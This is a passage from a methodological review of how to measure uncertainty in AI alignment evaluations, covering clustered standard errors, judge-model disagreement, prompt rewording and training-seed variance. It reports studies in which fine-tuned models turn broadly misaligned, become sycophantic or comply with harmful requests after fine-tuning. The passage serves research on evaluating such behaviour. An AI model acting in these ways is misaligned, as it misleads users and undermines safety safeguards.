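where *B* is now the baseline's score. The covariance is positive when the two models tend to find the same questions hard. It comes entirely from the questions, because the random draws behind one model's answer are independent of those behind the other's. Pairing therefore shrinks the question term, while the sampling noise of the two models still adds up in full.

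Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 4 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is √2 times larger when they are tested on separate questions, so their scores must differ by 11 points to be significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
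|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing does not remove sampling noise, and averaging does not remove differences in difficulty between questions. Neither method gets below 8 points on its own, but using both brings the figure down to between 2 and 4 points.

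In a paired comparison, sampling noise is usually larger than question noise. On MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from sampling. The gap was wider for two models that Wang tracked through training from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The standard error from the questions was about a sixth of that from sampling, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter. The balance depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, sampling noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, though the total noise was about the same.

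All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the finding may not carry over to alignment. Wang's explanation is that today's models learn from similar data and so do well and badly on the same questions. An alignment intervention and its baseline usually share a starting model, which should make them even more alike. But the intervention may change behaviour a great deal on some questions and hardly at all on others. Pairing removes the difficulty common to both models but not this unevenness, so the question variance that remains is an interaction between model and question.

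The best measurements of this interaction come from tests of agents. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied generalizability theory to about 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks. In a standard linear analysis, consistent differences between models accounted for 0 to 7% of the variance in scores. The interaction between model and task accounted for 2 to 18%, and was larger on all nine benchmarks. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the interaction accounted for 13% and differences between models for 1%. So which model scores higher can depend heavily on which tasks the benchmark contains.

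That ordering is less certain than the nine-out-of-nine result suggests. A linear analysis treats pass-or-fail scores as continuous, which distorts the shares of variance when most scores are near zero, as on SciCode. In the Bayesian logistic analysis that Hardy and colleagues prefer, the interaction was larger on only five of the nine benchmarks, and the order reversed on SciCode.

An interaction with tasks shrinks as more tasks are added. Hardy and colleagues studied benchmarks that test systems, each consisting of a model and a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions). They found that the benchmarks rank fixed systems very consistently, with reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. The reliabilities for the underlying models were only 0.148 to 0.841, because a model's rank also depends on its scaffold and each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds. Even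 an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliabilities for models by no more than 0.10.

Training runs create the same kind of limit for alignment interventions. Pairing on questions cancels the variation two models share from taking the same test, but not the effect of a lucky training run, which affects only one of them. Wang sometimes counts training seeds as a source of prediction noise, but averaging more answers does not remove their effect. The paper's appendix explains that each answer has its own random draws, so the noise is independent from question to question, whereas all of a model's answers depend on a single training seed.

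Wang also used the paired test to compare models that differed only in their training seed. If the seed made no difference, about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. Significant differences were more common than that on one question-answering benchmark (nq) and rarer on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The excess on nq reflects real differences between particular models, but not between recipes, since both models in each pair were trained with the same recipe.

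### Many answers to a few questions

Studies of emergent misalignment often ask few questions and sample many answers to each. Miller warns against computing the standard error as *s*/√*n* with *n* as the total number of answers, because answers to the same question are not independent observations. With a hundred answers to each of eight questions, for example, setting *n* = 800 would be invalid.

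In the previous section's invented example, the variance of the effect between questions for one training run was 500 squared percentage points (400 + 100), and the sampling variance was 1,600. Treating the 800 answers to the 8 questions as independent gives a variance of 2,100/800 and a standard error of 1.6 points. The correct variance is 500/8 + 1,600/800, or 64.5, which gives a standard error of 8.0 points. The 800 answers therefore estimate the effect about as precisely as single answers to 33 different questions would.

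The remedy is a clustered standard error. The analyst takes each score's deviation from the overall mean, adds up the deviations within each cluster, squares those totals and sums the squares. The standard error is the square root of that sum, divided by the number of scores. If the answers in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation. When every question has the same number of answers, averaging the answers to each question and then applying the ordinary formula gives essentially the same result.

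Questions can also form clusters. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of three. For MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in several languages, the factor was 1.9. *evalci* (2026), a software library for Miller's methods, attributes the factor of three to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller measured it on related questions. With repeated answers the factor can be smaller or larger, and in the invented example it is five.

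Some tests have clusters at more than one level. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each item in a widely used file of 24 emergent-misalignment questions. The file contains open-ended prompts and variants of them that ask for JSON (a structured data format) or follow a code template. A model that answers "How do I make a quick buck?" badly in one format may well answer it badly in the others. The 2,400 answers are therefore grouped into 24 items, which are grouped into about eight underlying questions, and the standard error should treat those eight as the clusters.

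With so few clusters, even the right formula gives intervals that are too narrow. Its multiplier of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which an average of many independent values is approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that such intervals usually understate the uncertainty dramatically on small benchmarks (fewer than a few hundred data points, according to its full title). For eight questions, the usual correction raises the multiplier to 2.36, so the margin in the invented example is about ±19 points. Pooling the 800 answers would have given ±3. The corrected multiplier still assumes that the questions' effects are roughly normal, which is doubtful when a few questions produce most of the misalignment.

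### Eight selected questions and 48 pre-registered ones

The eight questions come from Betley and colleagues (2025), who discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Many later studies reuse them, including *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which lists all eight. One is "hey I feel bored". Others ask what the model would do as ruler of the world, or which historical figures it would invite to a dinner party.

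Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after the fact, for "showcasing interesting behavior", but they also used 48 pre-registered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight questions and 6% on the 48, and they suggest that selection explains the gap.

Ordinary sampling variance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Schreiber and Goldstein's replication gives a rough idea of how much the questions differ. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. The difference in misalignment between the two models ranged from 2.1 points on one of the eight questions to 32.1 on another. Whatever the other six differences are, the standard deviation across the eight questions must be between 8 and 16 points. If questions in general vary this much,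 the averages of eight and of 48 randomly chosen questions would differ with a standard error of 3 to 6 points. The observed gap of 14 points is 2.3 to 4.6 times that standard error. At the lower end of that range, chance is still a conceivable explanation.

Selection is the better explanation because the eight questions were not chosen at random. Selection produces bias, which no interval computed from those eight questions can reveal. A bootstrap over them would centre on 20%, and so would a new test with ten times as many answers to the same questions.

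It is less clear why the eight selected questions gave different results from the 48. The 48 questions cover creative writing, vulnerable users, medical advice and problems with humans, so part of the gap may reflect a different mix of topics. The eight might also suit the model on which the team first tried them. A reader commented on the forum post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that an open model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, gave 4–5% misaligned answers on both sets, which would support the second explanation.

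Broader evidence from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, points the other way. They fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets, and the plain versions of the original questions almost always drew the most misaligned answers. Those questions probably do draw out more misalignment than most, in many models. On their two larger question sets, Zhang and colleagues also predicted 20–50% of the variance between questions in later alignment scores, using the model's internal activations on each prompt before fine-tuning. These differences are lasting properties of the questions, so sampling more answers to each question will not average them away.

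Whether a team can treat the eight questions as fixed depends on what it claims. One question is enough to show that emergent misalignment can happen, even if someone picked it for its striking answers, provided the answers are clearly harmful and clearly unrelated to the training data. The team then only has to account for sampling noise. Wang compares this to a driving-theory test with published questions, where the aim is to get those particular questions right.

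A fixed set of questions also works for comparing two interventions, if the researchers limit their conclusion to those questions. Even then, the baseline needs fresh answers and preferably a fresh training run. If a team picks questions on which one model did especially badly, some of that was luck, and the next model will look better on them whether or not the intervention works.

Neither argument covers claims about how misaligned a model is in general or how much an intervention reduces that misalignment. For such claims, the questions are a random facet, so the team has to say what population they represent, choose them without looking at the answers, and use enough of them. Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,414 questions by asking three AI models what people commonly ask chatbots. When they tested whether a pretrained model's score on each question predicted the fine-tuned model's score,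 the average correlation was close to 0.3 on both this set and the 24-item file. The correlation was significant at the 1% level for three of five models on the large set and for none of 16 on the small one.

Schreiber and Goldstein built a benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences for the model to complete, 30 in each of eight categories such as deception and power-seeking, and sampled three completions of each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code raised misalignment on this benchmark by 13.4 points, so the effect does not depend on the original eight questions. The 240 prompts probably provide less information than 240 independent prompts would, because the researchers wrote a smaller number of seed prompts by hand, had a language model produce variations, and filtered the results. Variations on one seed form a cluster, as do questions about one passage.

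Even with a larger set of questions, evaluators must decide what to average over. Domingues and colleagues report changes in eight kinds of behaviour separately. They found that a single misalignment rate reflects the overall size of the problem reasonably well but can hide large differences in which behaviours changed. In generalizability theory, reporting the behaviours separately treats them as a fixed facet and the prompts within each one as random. Readers interested mainly in deception can then see a separate figure for it, with an interval that depends on the number of deception prompts rather than the size of the whole benchmark.

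## Prompt wording and judge models

After choosing its questions, a team has to decide how to phrase them, how to instruct the judge, and which model to use as the judge. Rewording the questions can change how the tested model behaves, while rewording the judge's instructions can only change how existing answers are scored. Most studies vary only one of the two, so a small effect from one kind of rewording is weak evidence about the other.

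The choice of judge can change a result substantially even when the wording stays the same. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing model safety, used GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with identical instructions to grade the same 190 turns from attempts to extract harmful help. The two judges agreed on 83.7% of the turns, but GPT-4o graded 12.1% as full compliance and GPT-5.2 only 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o was the judge that found it. *MUSE* kept GPT-5.2 as its judge, partly because GPT-4o was also playing the attacker and was one of the models under test.

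Subtracting one model's rate from another's only partly solves this, because the judge's strictness here changes the rate by a factor of more than two instead of adding a fixed number of points. If an intervention halved the number of successful attacks under both judges, the measured effect would be about 6 points with GPT-4o as the judge and a little over 2 points with GPT-5.2.

### Variance in safety judgements

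*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures these facets in the most detail. The safety part of the study uses 141 items from AILuminate, a benchmark covering twelve categories of hazard. Each item pairs a question with an answer that a model has already given, so the tested model is fixed and only the grading varies. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled every item safe or unsafe. Each judge labelled each item eight times for every combination of five versions of the grading instructions and three temperatures, which gave 50,760 judgements in total.

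| Source of variance | Share of the variance of a single judgement |
|---|---|
| Item × judge | 43.9% |
| Residual, mostly differences between repeats | 28% |
| Items within a hazard category | 18% |
| Hazard categories | 4% |
| Item × wording of the judge's instructions | 4% |
| Everything else, including each judge's overall strictness | 2% |

The judge models gave fairly similar overall rates of unsafe answers but differed in which answers they labeled unsafe. The wording of their instructions accounted for under 5% of the variance, nearly all of it from the interaction between wording and item. On the log-odds scale, which suits rates close to 0 or 1, the interaction between item and judge accounted for an even larger share of the variance, 87.0%.

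There is good evidence that the interaction is not caused by weaker judges making mistakes. Messing compared the original three judges with two other trios on 24 of the items. The interaction made up 60.6% of the variance for three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), 28.3% for three open-weight models and 23.8% for the original trio. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the original trio's share was almost twice as high on the full set of items, and a share can also rise when the other components shrink.

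The amount of disagreement also depends on the subject, with repeated verdicts varying least on specialised advice and most on sex crimes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit harms such as violence. Both findings can be true, because a judge that overlooks the same problem every time is still consistent. The overall safe rate in Messing's data was 94.2%, so a judge could often repeat its verdict just by answering "safe".

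Hardy and Kim found a similar pattern when they compared their sixteen models' ratings of school lessons with how much the pupils later learned. The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variance in squared error, the choice of prompt for about 2%, and the three-way interaction between model, rating task and lesson for 19%. The estimate for prompts is very uncertain (95% interval 0 to 58%). They warn that a prompt can occasionally cause a large error even though its typical effect is small.

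Averaging over judges reduces the interaction. Messing estimates that using three wordings and three judges, rather than one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many calls to the judges. Most of the gain comes from the additional judges. Cutting the full design to one judge would raise the variance of the average by 106%, whereas adding five more repeats to the full design would lower it by less than 0.1%.

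### Why adding items can make an interval less trustworthy

With the same amount of grading, a team could instead have one judge grade nine times as many items. This would reduce the variance from everything that varies independently from item to item, including the large interaction in the table, but it would not reduce a shift that a judge or a wording causes equally across all items.

Messing checked how much such shifts matter by treating each of the 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature as a separate study, computing an item-only interval for each, and checking whether it contained the average over all 45. The intervals were meant to contain that average 95% of the time, but did so 80% of the time on the safety items and only 49% on a test that rated the political ideology of answers. Intervals that allowed for the grading setup contained it 93% of the time in both cases.

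Messing attributes the shortfall on safety to the interaction between item and judge, but a more likely cause is a component so small that it barely shows in the table. An item-only interval already includes disagreements that vary independently from item to item, so the interaction is unlikely to be the main reason.

With a safe rate of 94.2%, a single safe-or-unsafe judgement has a variance of 0.942 × 0.058, or about 0.055. The interaction accounts for 43.9% of this, or 0.024, but averaging over 141 items reduces it to 0.024/141, a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Averaging does not reduce a shift common to all items. If such a shift made up just 1% of the variance, it would add 0.00055 to the variance of the average, a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and so would affect the final score more than the interaction does.

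Coverage falls as items are added, for the same reason that false positives became more common with a single training run. With 141 items and one judgement of each, the item-only standard error is about 2.0 points. If the common shift is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the interval contains the true average about 79% of the time. With 1,410 items, the standard error falls to 0.6 points but the shift stays the same size, so coverage drops to about 39%.

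In a simulation by Messing, coverage fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Messing deliberately enlarged some of the shared components to make the failure visible, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate its usual size. The failure was milder in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. When model judges graded 4,676 of its matches, item-only intervals had reasonable coverage with samples of 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000.

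Comparing two models cancels any shift in scores that affects both equally, but it does not remove any tendency of the judge to favour one of them. Messing's decomposition does not measure that tendency.

### The ceiling with a single judge

Anand, who also audited the 628 papers, did measure it. The object of measurement was a model with a particular prompt configuration, and Anand tested 42 of these, from fourteen models with three configurations each. Nine judges scored their answers to items from several benchmarks, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. The benchmarks test general answer quality, not alignment. One of them is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics.

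Let σ²ₘ be the variance between systems, σ²ₘᵢ the interaction between system and item, σ²ₘⱼ the interaction between system and judge, σ²ₘᵢⱼ the interaction of all three, and σ²ₑ the residual. The relative error variance is

σ²ₘᵢ/*n*ᵢ + σ²ₘⱼ/*n*ⱼ + σ²ₘᵢⱼ/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ*n*ᵣ)

where *n*ᵣ now counts repeated gradings of one answer by one judge. Reliability is again σ²ₘ divided by the sum of σ²ₘ and this error. With one judge, *n*ⱼ is 1. As the number of items grows without limit, the first, third and fourth terms go to zero, but the second contains no *n*ᵢ and stays at σ²ₘⱼ. The reliability therefore cannot exceed

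σ²ₘ/(σ²ₘ + σ²ₘⱼ)

Adding test items does not remove a judge model's bias toward one system's style, because the judge gives that style higher scores across items. Extra items fail to remove the variance between training runs for the same mathematical reason.

The ceiling's height depends on which judges a team might have used. Anand calculated it for all nine judges and again for only the six current models. The other three are a deliberately weak judge, an older model, and a second copy of one judge accessed through another provider.

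| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items (nine / six) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Items selected to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

A ceiling of 0.600 means that σ²ₘⱼ is two thirds as large as the real variance between systems. At 0.798 it is about a quarter. Anand treats the six current judges as the main case, which seems right, since few teams would choose a weak judge on purpose. On that basis, three of the four item sets can pass 0.8, a common threshold for acceptable reliability, with a single judge. MT-Bench falls short by a negligible amount.

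The judge's instructions can matter as much as the panel. Anand's main results use a generic 0–5 rubric. Switching to MT-Bench's template, which has a 1–10 scale and includes reference answers for the mathematics, reasoning and coding questions, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched systems, items and judges. (The figure for six current judges is also 0.798, by coincidence.) The number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3. This is consistent with the small wording component in the safety study, because that study's five wordings were paraphrases of one instruction, whereas Anand changed the scale and gave the judge new information.

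Reliability also depends on how much the systems differ. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the variance on three of the four item sets. A fine-tuned model and its baseline may be more alike than any two of those models. For an alignment effect, the smallest difference that would be significant is therefore more useful than reliability, because it does not depend on the variance between systems, σ²ₘ. It is roughly 1.96 times the square root of twice the relative error variance.

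With one judge and 30 items, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on the 0–5 scale, based on the nine-judge panel. Resampling only the items, as careful authors do today, gave a margin of 0.34 to 0.49 points. For MT-Bench, increasing the number of items from 30 to the full 80 lowered the smallest detectable difference only from 0.63 to 0.54 points. All seventeen MT-Bench improvements that Anand found in published papers were smaller than 0.54 points.

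These figures may be too pessimistic for comparing an intervention with its baseline. The formula assumes that a judge's preferences for the two systems are unrelated. Two versions of one model often share a style, so some of the judge's preference would cancel. But safety training can also change style, for example by adding warnings or making answers longer, and length explained 13–17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. No one has published σ²ₘⱼ for pairs of models before and after an alignment intervention, and a team could estimate it only by having several judges grade both versions.

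The judges also need to be different from one another. Serving the same model through another provider produced at most 5% of the disagreement between distinct current models. Among five open-weight judges, disagreement was 2.17 times greater between model families than within them. Asking one judge for the same verdict again helps little, and can mislead if the repeats are stored copies of earlier responses. In Anand's first attempt, the service relaying the requests returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

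Human graders are subject to the same limit. On SummEval, a set of article summaries that people had already rated, the ratio of raters' disagreement about systems to the real variance between systems was 0.07 to 0.13 for model judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. But model judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but raised the rank correlation with the experts only from 0.596 to 0.710. When Hardy and Kim kept only the lessons on which several models gave the same rating, the ratings often matched pupils' learning less well than before, probably because the models shared a mistaken idea of good teaching.

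### Comparing answers in pairs

Anand also tests the strongest objection to the ceiling, that it comes from asking judges for a score. Many benchmarks instead show the judge two answers and ask which is better. Anand used this format to compare twelve systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items. Four judges graded every pair twice in each order. When the two orders were averaged, the ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000, and one judge was enough.

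The estimate comes from only eleven systems, after one was excluded for missing data, and some of them are old, weak models that are easy to tell apart. The ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974 without the models from 2023. So the improvement is probably real, at least for general answer quality, and the low ceilings come more from scoring on a generic rubric than from using models as judges.

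In pairwise grading, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first than when the judge saw it second. This advantage varied between systems with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and reached 25 points for one of them, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. A team that always put its own model first would overstate its win rate by 4.3 points relative to the average of both orders, which is more than half the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of this kind. Running both orders removes the bias but doubles the number of calls.

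Messing's ideology test appears to show the opposite. Pairwise grading raised the share of variance connected with judges from 14.5% to 49.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first answer in 5–15% of cases, depending on the setup, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55–71%. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies count different things as error. A judge's general preference for one position changes the overall rate, which is what Messing was estimating, but it largely cancels out when a single judge compares many systems and each appears in both positions. The task may matter too, since judging which of two answers is more conservative is different from judging which is better. The 0.986 may therefore not apply to pairwise judgements of honesty or harm.

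### Rewording the questions put to the tested model

The safety study's small variance component for wording covers only changes to the judge's prompt. In July 2026, a small team ran a five-day project on rewording the prompts given to the models being tested, and got much less tidy results. They tested fourteen models for dishonesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini produced 26 variations of each original prompt, from typing errors and format changes to changes of tone and framing.

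The effects were inconsistent. A variation that worsened one model's score often left another's unchanged or improved it, and deeper changes did not have larger effects than superficial ones. More capable models were not generally more stable. The clearest exception was presenting a situation as hypothetical, which raised sycophancy, especially in less capable models, though a few weak Llama models produced much of that trend. Rewording the prompt also changed nearly every model's score on the sycophancy test more than repeating the original prompt did. The evidence for this was weaker on the other two tests.

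Several differences in design explain much of the apparent disagreement with Messing. Most basically, a judge reading "Is this response safe?" in five equivalent forms has the same task each time, while a model whose user sounds upset or describes a hypothetical case faces a different situation and may reasonably change its behaviour. Messing's paraphrases also probably varied less than wordings from different research teams would. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, and Messing accepts that machine-written paraphrases may resemble one another more.

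Tested models, like judges, can be stable under paraphrase, at least when answers are simply right or wrong. Messing varied the prompt wording given to tested models on 200 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Across five wordings, wording alone accounted for 0.5% of the variance of a single answer, and its interaction with questions accounted for 7.6%. But this result depends on what counts as a paraphrase. One of the five wordings omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it were cut off. According to a revised analysis, which excludes that wording, counting those replies as wrong would raise wording's share of the variance of the average score to 70%.

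The number of questions also matters, because the effect of rewording can differ from question to question. These differences average out over 141 or 200 questions, but the five-day project had only two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion and three for sycophancy. It collected four answers to each reworded prompt, so a model's honesty score for one variation is based on about eight answers. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error from sampling alone is 18 percentage points. With roughly 1,100 combinations of variation, model and test, some large changes in both directions would appear even if rewording had no effect. The project is reasonable evidence that wording can affect alignment scores, particularly for sycophancy, but not of how large the effect usually is.

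Two other studies of sycophancy help separate the effects of framing from those of wording. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested several kinds of pressure on models, such as an appeal to authority, with three further paraphrases of each. On the log-odds scale, the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of the same kind. If spread here means a standard deviation, paraphrasing accounts for about 18% of the combined variance. Paraphrasing did not change which pressure had the strongest effect, but it left the order of the weaker ones partly unsettled.

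*SyPS* (2026) added requests for honesty to the prompt, including "Do not just validate my view; give your own honest assessment." On one dataset, the original request changed the sycophancy score by −0.196, and two paraphrases changed it by −0.182 on average. On another, the figures were −0.042 and −0.029. Paraphrasing did not change the direction of the average effect on either dataset, but it reduced the smaller effect by nearly a third. The averages don't show how much the results for the two paraphrases differed.

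The kind of pressure in a prompt, such as "authority" or "hypothetical", is best treated as a fixed facet, because an average over kinds has no obvious meaning. Paraphrases within a kind are best treated as a random facet. A team that reports sycophancy under an appeal to authority usually means any such appeal, and a prompt with one wording is only a single sample of those appeals.

For an alignment intervention, the most important component is the interaction between wording and intervention. It could be large if fine-tuning taught the model to respond to particular phrases, which may happen when the training examples and test questions share a template. None of the studies above compares a model before and after an intervention under several wordings, so the size of this interaction is unknown. A team can measure it without additional training by putting reworded questions to models it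 already has. The prompt templates used to build some steering vectors are a separate matter, because they change the intervention itself.

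## Random seeds in fine-tuning

A team can change its questions or its judge without retraining the model, but to measure how much the training run affects the results, it has to fine-tune again, usually changing only the seed.

### What a seed controls

Computers generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Many teams fine-tune with LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Part of the adapter starts at zero and part at random values, so runs with different seeds start with different adapters, even though the models behave identically before the first training step. The seed can also set the order of the examples and, if the run uses dropout, which parts of the network are switched off at each step. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns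 from rewards for its own answers, the seed also affects which answers it samples during training.

The seed controls only the parts of the program that use it. In *DAGent* (2026), a study of research agents, it sets the order of the data and the adapter's starting values. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026), it sets only the order of the data, and the starting values vary without a seed. Han's runs are still valid repetitions because each began with new starting values, but none can be recreated from its seed.

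Hardware adds variation that a seed cannot control. A graphics processor (GPU) adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs. Because the GPU rounds intermediate results, a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and these differences can grow over thousands of training steps. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reinforcement-learning study, fixed its seeds but warns that its software can still produce different results from the same seed.

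Training can be repeated exactly in some settings. *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, produced identical weights in all five runs with the same seed. With five different seeds, the standard deviation of the final reward was 7% of the mean.

Hardware variation is more of a problem for recreating a particular model than for estimating the variance between runs. Each new run has its own hardware variation as well as a new seed, so the spread of the results includes both.

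### Training seeds and answer seeds

Researchers also use "seed" for the number that controls a finished model's choice of words. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested fixed models on harmful requests, using five such seeds at each temperature. At temperature 1, each model refused with some seeds and complied with others on between 12% and 24% of the requests. Even at temperature 0, this happened on 5–12% of them, which the paper attributes to GPU arithmetic and inconsistent judging. The models were not retrained, so all of this variation is noise in the answers and their grading.

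*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the two meanings get mixed up. The paper trains a "patch", a short sequence of learned vectors placed before every prompt, to make models less toxic. Its table on seed sensitivity compares seeds 39 and 42 and calls the results "highly stable across seeds". For the patched Llama-2-7B, 19.1% of prompts drew at least one toxic answer with one seed and 18.3% with the other.

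But the table also gives two results for the unpatched model, 93.1% and 92.5%. That model had no training to repeat, so its seed can only have controlled the sampling of answers. Arif and colleagues do not mention retraining the patch, so the table is evidence of how precisely they measured one patch, and probably not of what a second training run would produce.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that training could be sensitive to its starting point. When the patch started from the text of a safety instruction, 82% of prompts produced no toxic answer, compared with 34% when it started from random values. This compares two kinds of starting point, not two random seeds, but it is a reason to actually retrain with different seeds.

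Some papers do not explain what their random seeds controlled. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) is one example, and it reports only averages over three runs with different seeds. Its models were trained on advice that is harmless in its own context, such as choosing farm animals by sex, and tested on related questions about people. In the gender-equality test, misalignment rose from at most 3.4% to at least 29%, so the missing detail hardly matters. In the physical-safety test, misalignment rose by only about 6 percentage points in the two Llama models. Changing the seed alone has produced differences of that size elsewhere, so readers would need to see the three separate results.

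A chapter of *What Broke & Why* on planning experiments advises teams to base the number of seeds on the spread between independent training runs, not on the spread across prompts or between checkpoints from one run.

### Safety and bias after fine-tuning

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reviews research from years earlier on training seeds in BERT and similar models. It cites findings that models differing only in their seed reached nearly the same accuracy but disagreed on individual answers and generalised differently to unfamiliar data. (Pretraining has its own seed, which is a separate source of variance.) These findings are relevant to alignment because its tests often involve situations not covered by the fine-tuning data, where training does less to make different runs behave the same way.

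In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied how ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using five seeds for each model and dataset pair. Each run made five passes over the data, and they saved the model after each one. They then gave each saved model 440 unsafe requests and used a judge model to measure the share of requests fulfilled.

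This harmfulness score rose above the original model's in every case, but how much it rose depended on the seed. The score varied most for Llama after four passes over Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. A team that trained one model with a safeguard and one without could therefore find a difference of up to 0.09 even if the safeguard did nothing.

Some of this gap is sampling noise, because the figures appear to come from answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7. For a score near 0.78 on 440 requests, sampling adds a standard deviation of at most √(0.78 × 0.22/440), or about 2 points. Five scores with that much noise would typically span less than 5 points, so the seeds probably account for much of the gap. But this gap is the widest of twenty (two models, two datasets and five numbers of passes), so the usual spread is smaller.

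Fraser and colleagues also found that the Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0. They warn that a team with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded otherwise, because the ranges across seeds overlap. The overlap alone does not establish this, because they tested the same models at both temperatures, and a seed that produces a more harmful model may raise both scores.

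The direction of the effect was consistent across seeds but not across models. GPT-4o-mini became less harmful when fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, possibly because OpenAI adds its own safeguards.

Han tested whether training a 27-billion-parameter model to answer in a shorter, plainer Korean style had side effects. The test used 8,139 questions about people in which the context does not give enough information to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". In three training runs, the share of answers that named the stereotyped person rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. The confidence interval, calculated from variation across questions, excluded zero only for the first run. A team that had trained only that model would have reported a significant effect about twice as large as the effects in the other two runs.

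The three models differ on these questions by more than measurement noise can explain, since testing one checkpoint twice changed its score by only 0.013 points. Part of the difference may be specific to these questions. That part would be an interaction between run and item rather than a shift across all items.

The most convincing evidence comes from a control in which Han trained three more models on the same prompts but with long answers in the original style. The share of stereotyped answers fell in all three, by 1.17 to 1.30 points. The results of the two groups of runs do not overlap, and their averages differ by 2.1 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 3.2 based on resampling the questions. A permutation test still gives a p-value of 0.10, the lowest it can give for three runs against three, because two of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three separate the results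 this completely.

The spread between runs also depended on the training text. In another version, Han kept the answers short but preserved their hedges and clarifying questions. The rate at which the model named someone instead of answering "unknown" changed by −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 points in the three runs. The gap between the highest and lowest results was 4.2 points, compared with 0.2 for the long-answer control. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, but this difference is probably too large to be chance. A published estimate of the variance between runs may therefore not apply to a different training text, even when the starting model, prompts and training settings are the same.

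How much results vary between seeds can depend on the measure. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and repeated three recipes with a second seed. Over 35 matched comparisons, the largest difference between the two seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests but 8.0 points for refusals on one set of harmless requests. A paper that reported only unsafe answers would make the training look more repeatable than it was. Part of the contrast may be a floor effect, since a rate close to zero has little room to vary.

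### Reinforcement learning and preference training

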